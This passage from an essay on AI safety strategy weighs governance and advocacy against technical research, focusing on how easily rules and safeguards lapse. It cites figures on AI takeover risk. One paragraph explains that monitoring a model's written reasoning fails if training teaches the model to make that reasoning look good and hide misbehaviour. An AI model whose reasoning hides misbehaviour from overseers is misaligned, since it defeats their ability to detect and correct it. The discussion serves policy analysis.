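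Amodei is more hopeful about voluntary adoption. In his November essay, he describes a "Race to the Top" in which other companies copy published safety methods and responsible practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in a practice after hearing this a few times. This probably works best for practices that job candidates can see and care about. Amodei also calls for legislation in the essay, so he evidently doesn't expect imitation to be enough.

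Engineers can also spread a method by making it easier to adopt. More than a year after Anthropic published constitutional classifiers, filters that screen users' requests and a model's answers, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* objected that nobody had turned them into a library other developers could install. Safety teams at small companies may have only a handful of people, so a shared library could achieve some of what a legal requirement would, without the risk that a legislature would repeal it.

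Where a method stays expensive, law and research are worth more together. In the worked example, the method's value falls by 4.7 when half the industry ignores it. A law requiring everyone to use it has a 30 percent chance of passing, so it would recover about 1.4 of that loss on average. The law would be possible only if research had produced the method.

### Safeguards that fail if they lapse once

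Some rules do good in proportion to the time they are in force. A rule that makes companies explain automated decisions helps people this year even if it is repealed next year. Other rules work only if they never lapse, such as a ban on publishing the weights of a model that could help someone make a pandemic virus. If the ban lapses for a month and a company publishes the weights, reinstating it achieves very little.

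Suppose both rules have a 10 percent chance of repeal each year, and nobody reinstates them. Over ten years, each will be in force for 5.9 years on average, so the rule on automated decisions delivers about 59 percent of its possible benefit. If someone would publish the dangerous model as soon as the ban ended, the ban has only a 35 percent chance of preventing publication for all ten years. Most studies of persistence estimate the average life of a policy, which can make a safeguard of this kind look much more useful than it is.

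The ban is still worth more than 35 percent of a permanent one if people use the delay to prepare. A model published in the sixth year might do less damage because vaccine makers had become faster or laboratories had begun to screen orders for dangerous DNA. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) similarly defends slower development as a way to give risk prevention time to keep up. A temporary limit can achieve this if somebody funds the preventive work while the limit lasts.

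Technical safeguards can lapse too. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers can read it for signs of misbehaviour. That works only if developers don't train the model to make its reasoning look good. Anthropic has admitted doing so by accident more than once, according to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. The research remained available throughout, but the protection depended on a company applying it correctly in every training run. For safeguards like this, technical work is not as much more durable than governance as it seems, and requiring outside checks could make the protection lapse less often.

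### Which governance work needs permanence

A person who has chosen governance still has to decide which kind, and reversibility affects some kinds far more than others.

| Governance work | Effect of easy reversal | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Treaties limiting AI development | Harmful | Each country holds back only if it expects the others to |
| Standing limits on the most dangerous systems | Harmful | One lapse may be enough |
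| Rules meant to change long-term investment | Harmful | Companies wait for repeal instead of investing |
| Trial rules | Helpful | The point is to learn and then change or end them |
| Early licensing schemes | Helpful if officials correct mistakes | The first tests and thresholds will often be wrong |
| Reporting duties | Mostly harmless | Officials keep what they have already learned |

Treaties suffer most from reversibility. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the world handles advanced AI well. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* points out that the plan depends on the United States and China reaching an agreement by 2029. Chinese negotiators would know that an American presidential election within four years could lead the United States to withdraw. People who work on treaties can reduce this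 problem by developing ways to verify compliance, since a country that can quickly detect cheating risks less by joining. They can't remove it, because verification doesn't stop a country from withdrawing openly.

Rules that rely on companies to invest can fail before anyone repeals them, because companies that expect repeal hold back from investing. This matters most for slow projects, such as the specially built data centres that may be needed to protect model weights from a hostile government.

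Advocates who need a rule to last can try to protect it politically. A comment under *Shift resources to advocacy now* advises endorsing only bills with sponsors from both parties, and calls it careless to have pushed for an executive order that only one party supported. But a bill that both parties will sponsor may be weaker or take longer to write. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* adds that officials who adopt a recommendation without understanding the reason for it can't defend it once it becomes inconvenient. Explaining to civil servants the danger a rule addresses may therefore help it survive more than clever drafting would.

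By contrast, *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) recommends that legislators treat AI policies as provisional and include procedures for revision and rollback from the start. It also warns that early interventions can set systems on a course that later regulation struggles to change. A trial rule is therefore useful only if its effects end when it is withdrawn.

Reporting duties belong near this end because officials keep what they have learned even after the duties are repealed. Supporters can still reasonably want these duties to last, since the duties do little harm even if they turn out to be a mistake.

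The formula also leaves out the damage that reversal can do to later campaigns. In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, Leicht agreed in 2025 that policy is usually hard to roll back, except in extraordinarily politicised areas. He feared that AI safety was becoming one, since Republicans associated it with Democrats and Democrats had done little to defend it. He advised against quick wins such as new state laws, because opponents would blame the safety movement for every startup that an unpopular law drove out. California, New York and Illinois went on to pass safety laws, and the Trump administration did attack state regulation. But the same administration signed an accord on outside audits in September 2026, so the early wins don't seem to have prevented later ones. A modest law may carry less of this risk than Leicht thought, though a broad licensing regime that failed publicly could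 still do the damage he feared.

### How people in the field have chosen

Few of the people who have changed direction since 2025, or urged others to, give repeal as their main reason. They disagree more about whether governments will act in time and whether companies will use what researchers find.

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* makes the fullest case for moving people into advocacy. Its author runs CeSIA, a French think tank that does advocacy and so would benefit from the shift. American AI governance had about 203 full-time researchers and 56 advocates in 2025, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. The post proposes equal numbers, or even three advocates for each researcher. The imbalance suggests that another advocate might add more than another researcher, but this depends on what advocates achieve, which the post acknowledges is hard to measure. The post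 also reports that AI safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 put advocacy, policy and governance first.

The post supports its case with estimates by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research. He put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45 percent if the world makes roughly its present effort, and at 7 percent under a strong, enforced international agreement with a slowdown. He later raised the second figure to 19 percent. These estimates show how much an agreement would reduce the risk, but not how likely anyone is to achieve one. On the later estimate, a campaign that made the agreement one percentage point more likely would reduce the risk by 0.26 points. A technical project could match that by cutting the 45 percent risk by about one part in 170. Neither seems impossible, and nobody knows which is easier.

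The post also answers Dean Ball's worry that early regulation will lock in bad rules. It argues that if the chance of a takeover is close to one in two, doing nothing is far more dangerous than lock-in. That is right if the rule would noticeably reduce the risk. A useless rule isn't worth having even when the risk is high, and a rule that blocked safety research could make things worse.

In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explains a move from technical work inside a company to METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems. Benton believes that competition makes every leading company invest too little in safety, and that engineers could build the tools for managing the pace of AI progress. In Benton's view, political will is missing, along with legal cover for companies that might otherwise break competition law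 by agreeing to hold back. Benton doubts that the will can develop while outsiders can't see what the companies are doing. Outside evaluation is technical work, but here it is valuable mostly for what it could do for policy.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, is more pessimistic about governments. In *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026), he doubts that enough regulation will arrive in time, even though the companies are asking for it. He founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI that is safe by design. In October 2026 he reported that Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million to its work. LawZero's research therefore also depends on politics, because a later government could decline to renew the funding. That government could not, however, withdraw results LawZero had already published.

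The chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute is leaving government to start a non-profit for alignment research. *Reflections on AISI* gives family reasons for the move and says governments still have a critical part to play. The author once thought that joining the institute meant setting technical research aside to advise on policy, but now considers that view mistaken, because independent researchers can do much more outside the AI companies than the author had realised. The new organisation will spread its effort across several approaches to alignment, since the author doesn't think any one of them is very likely to work.
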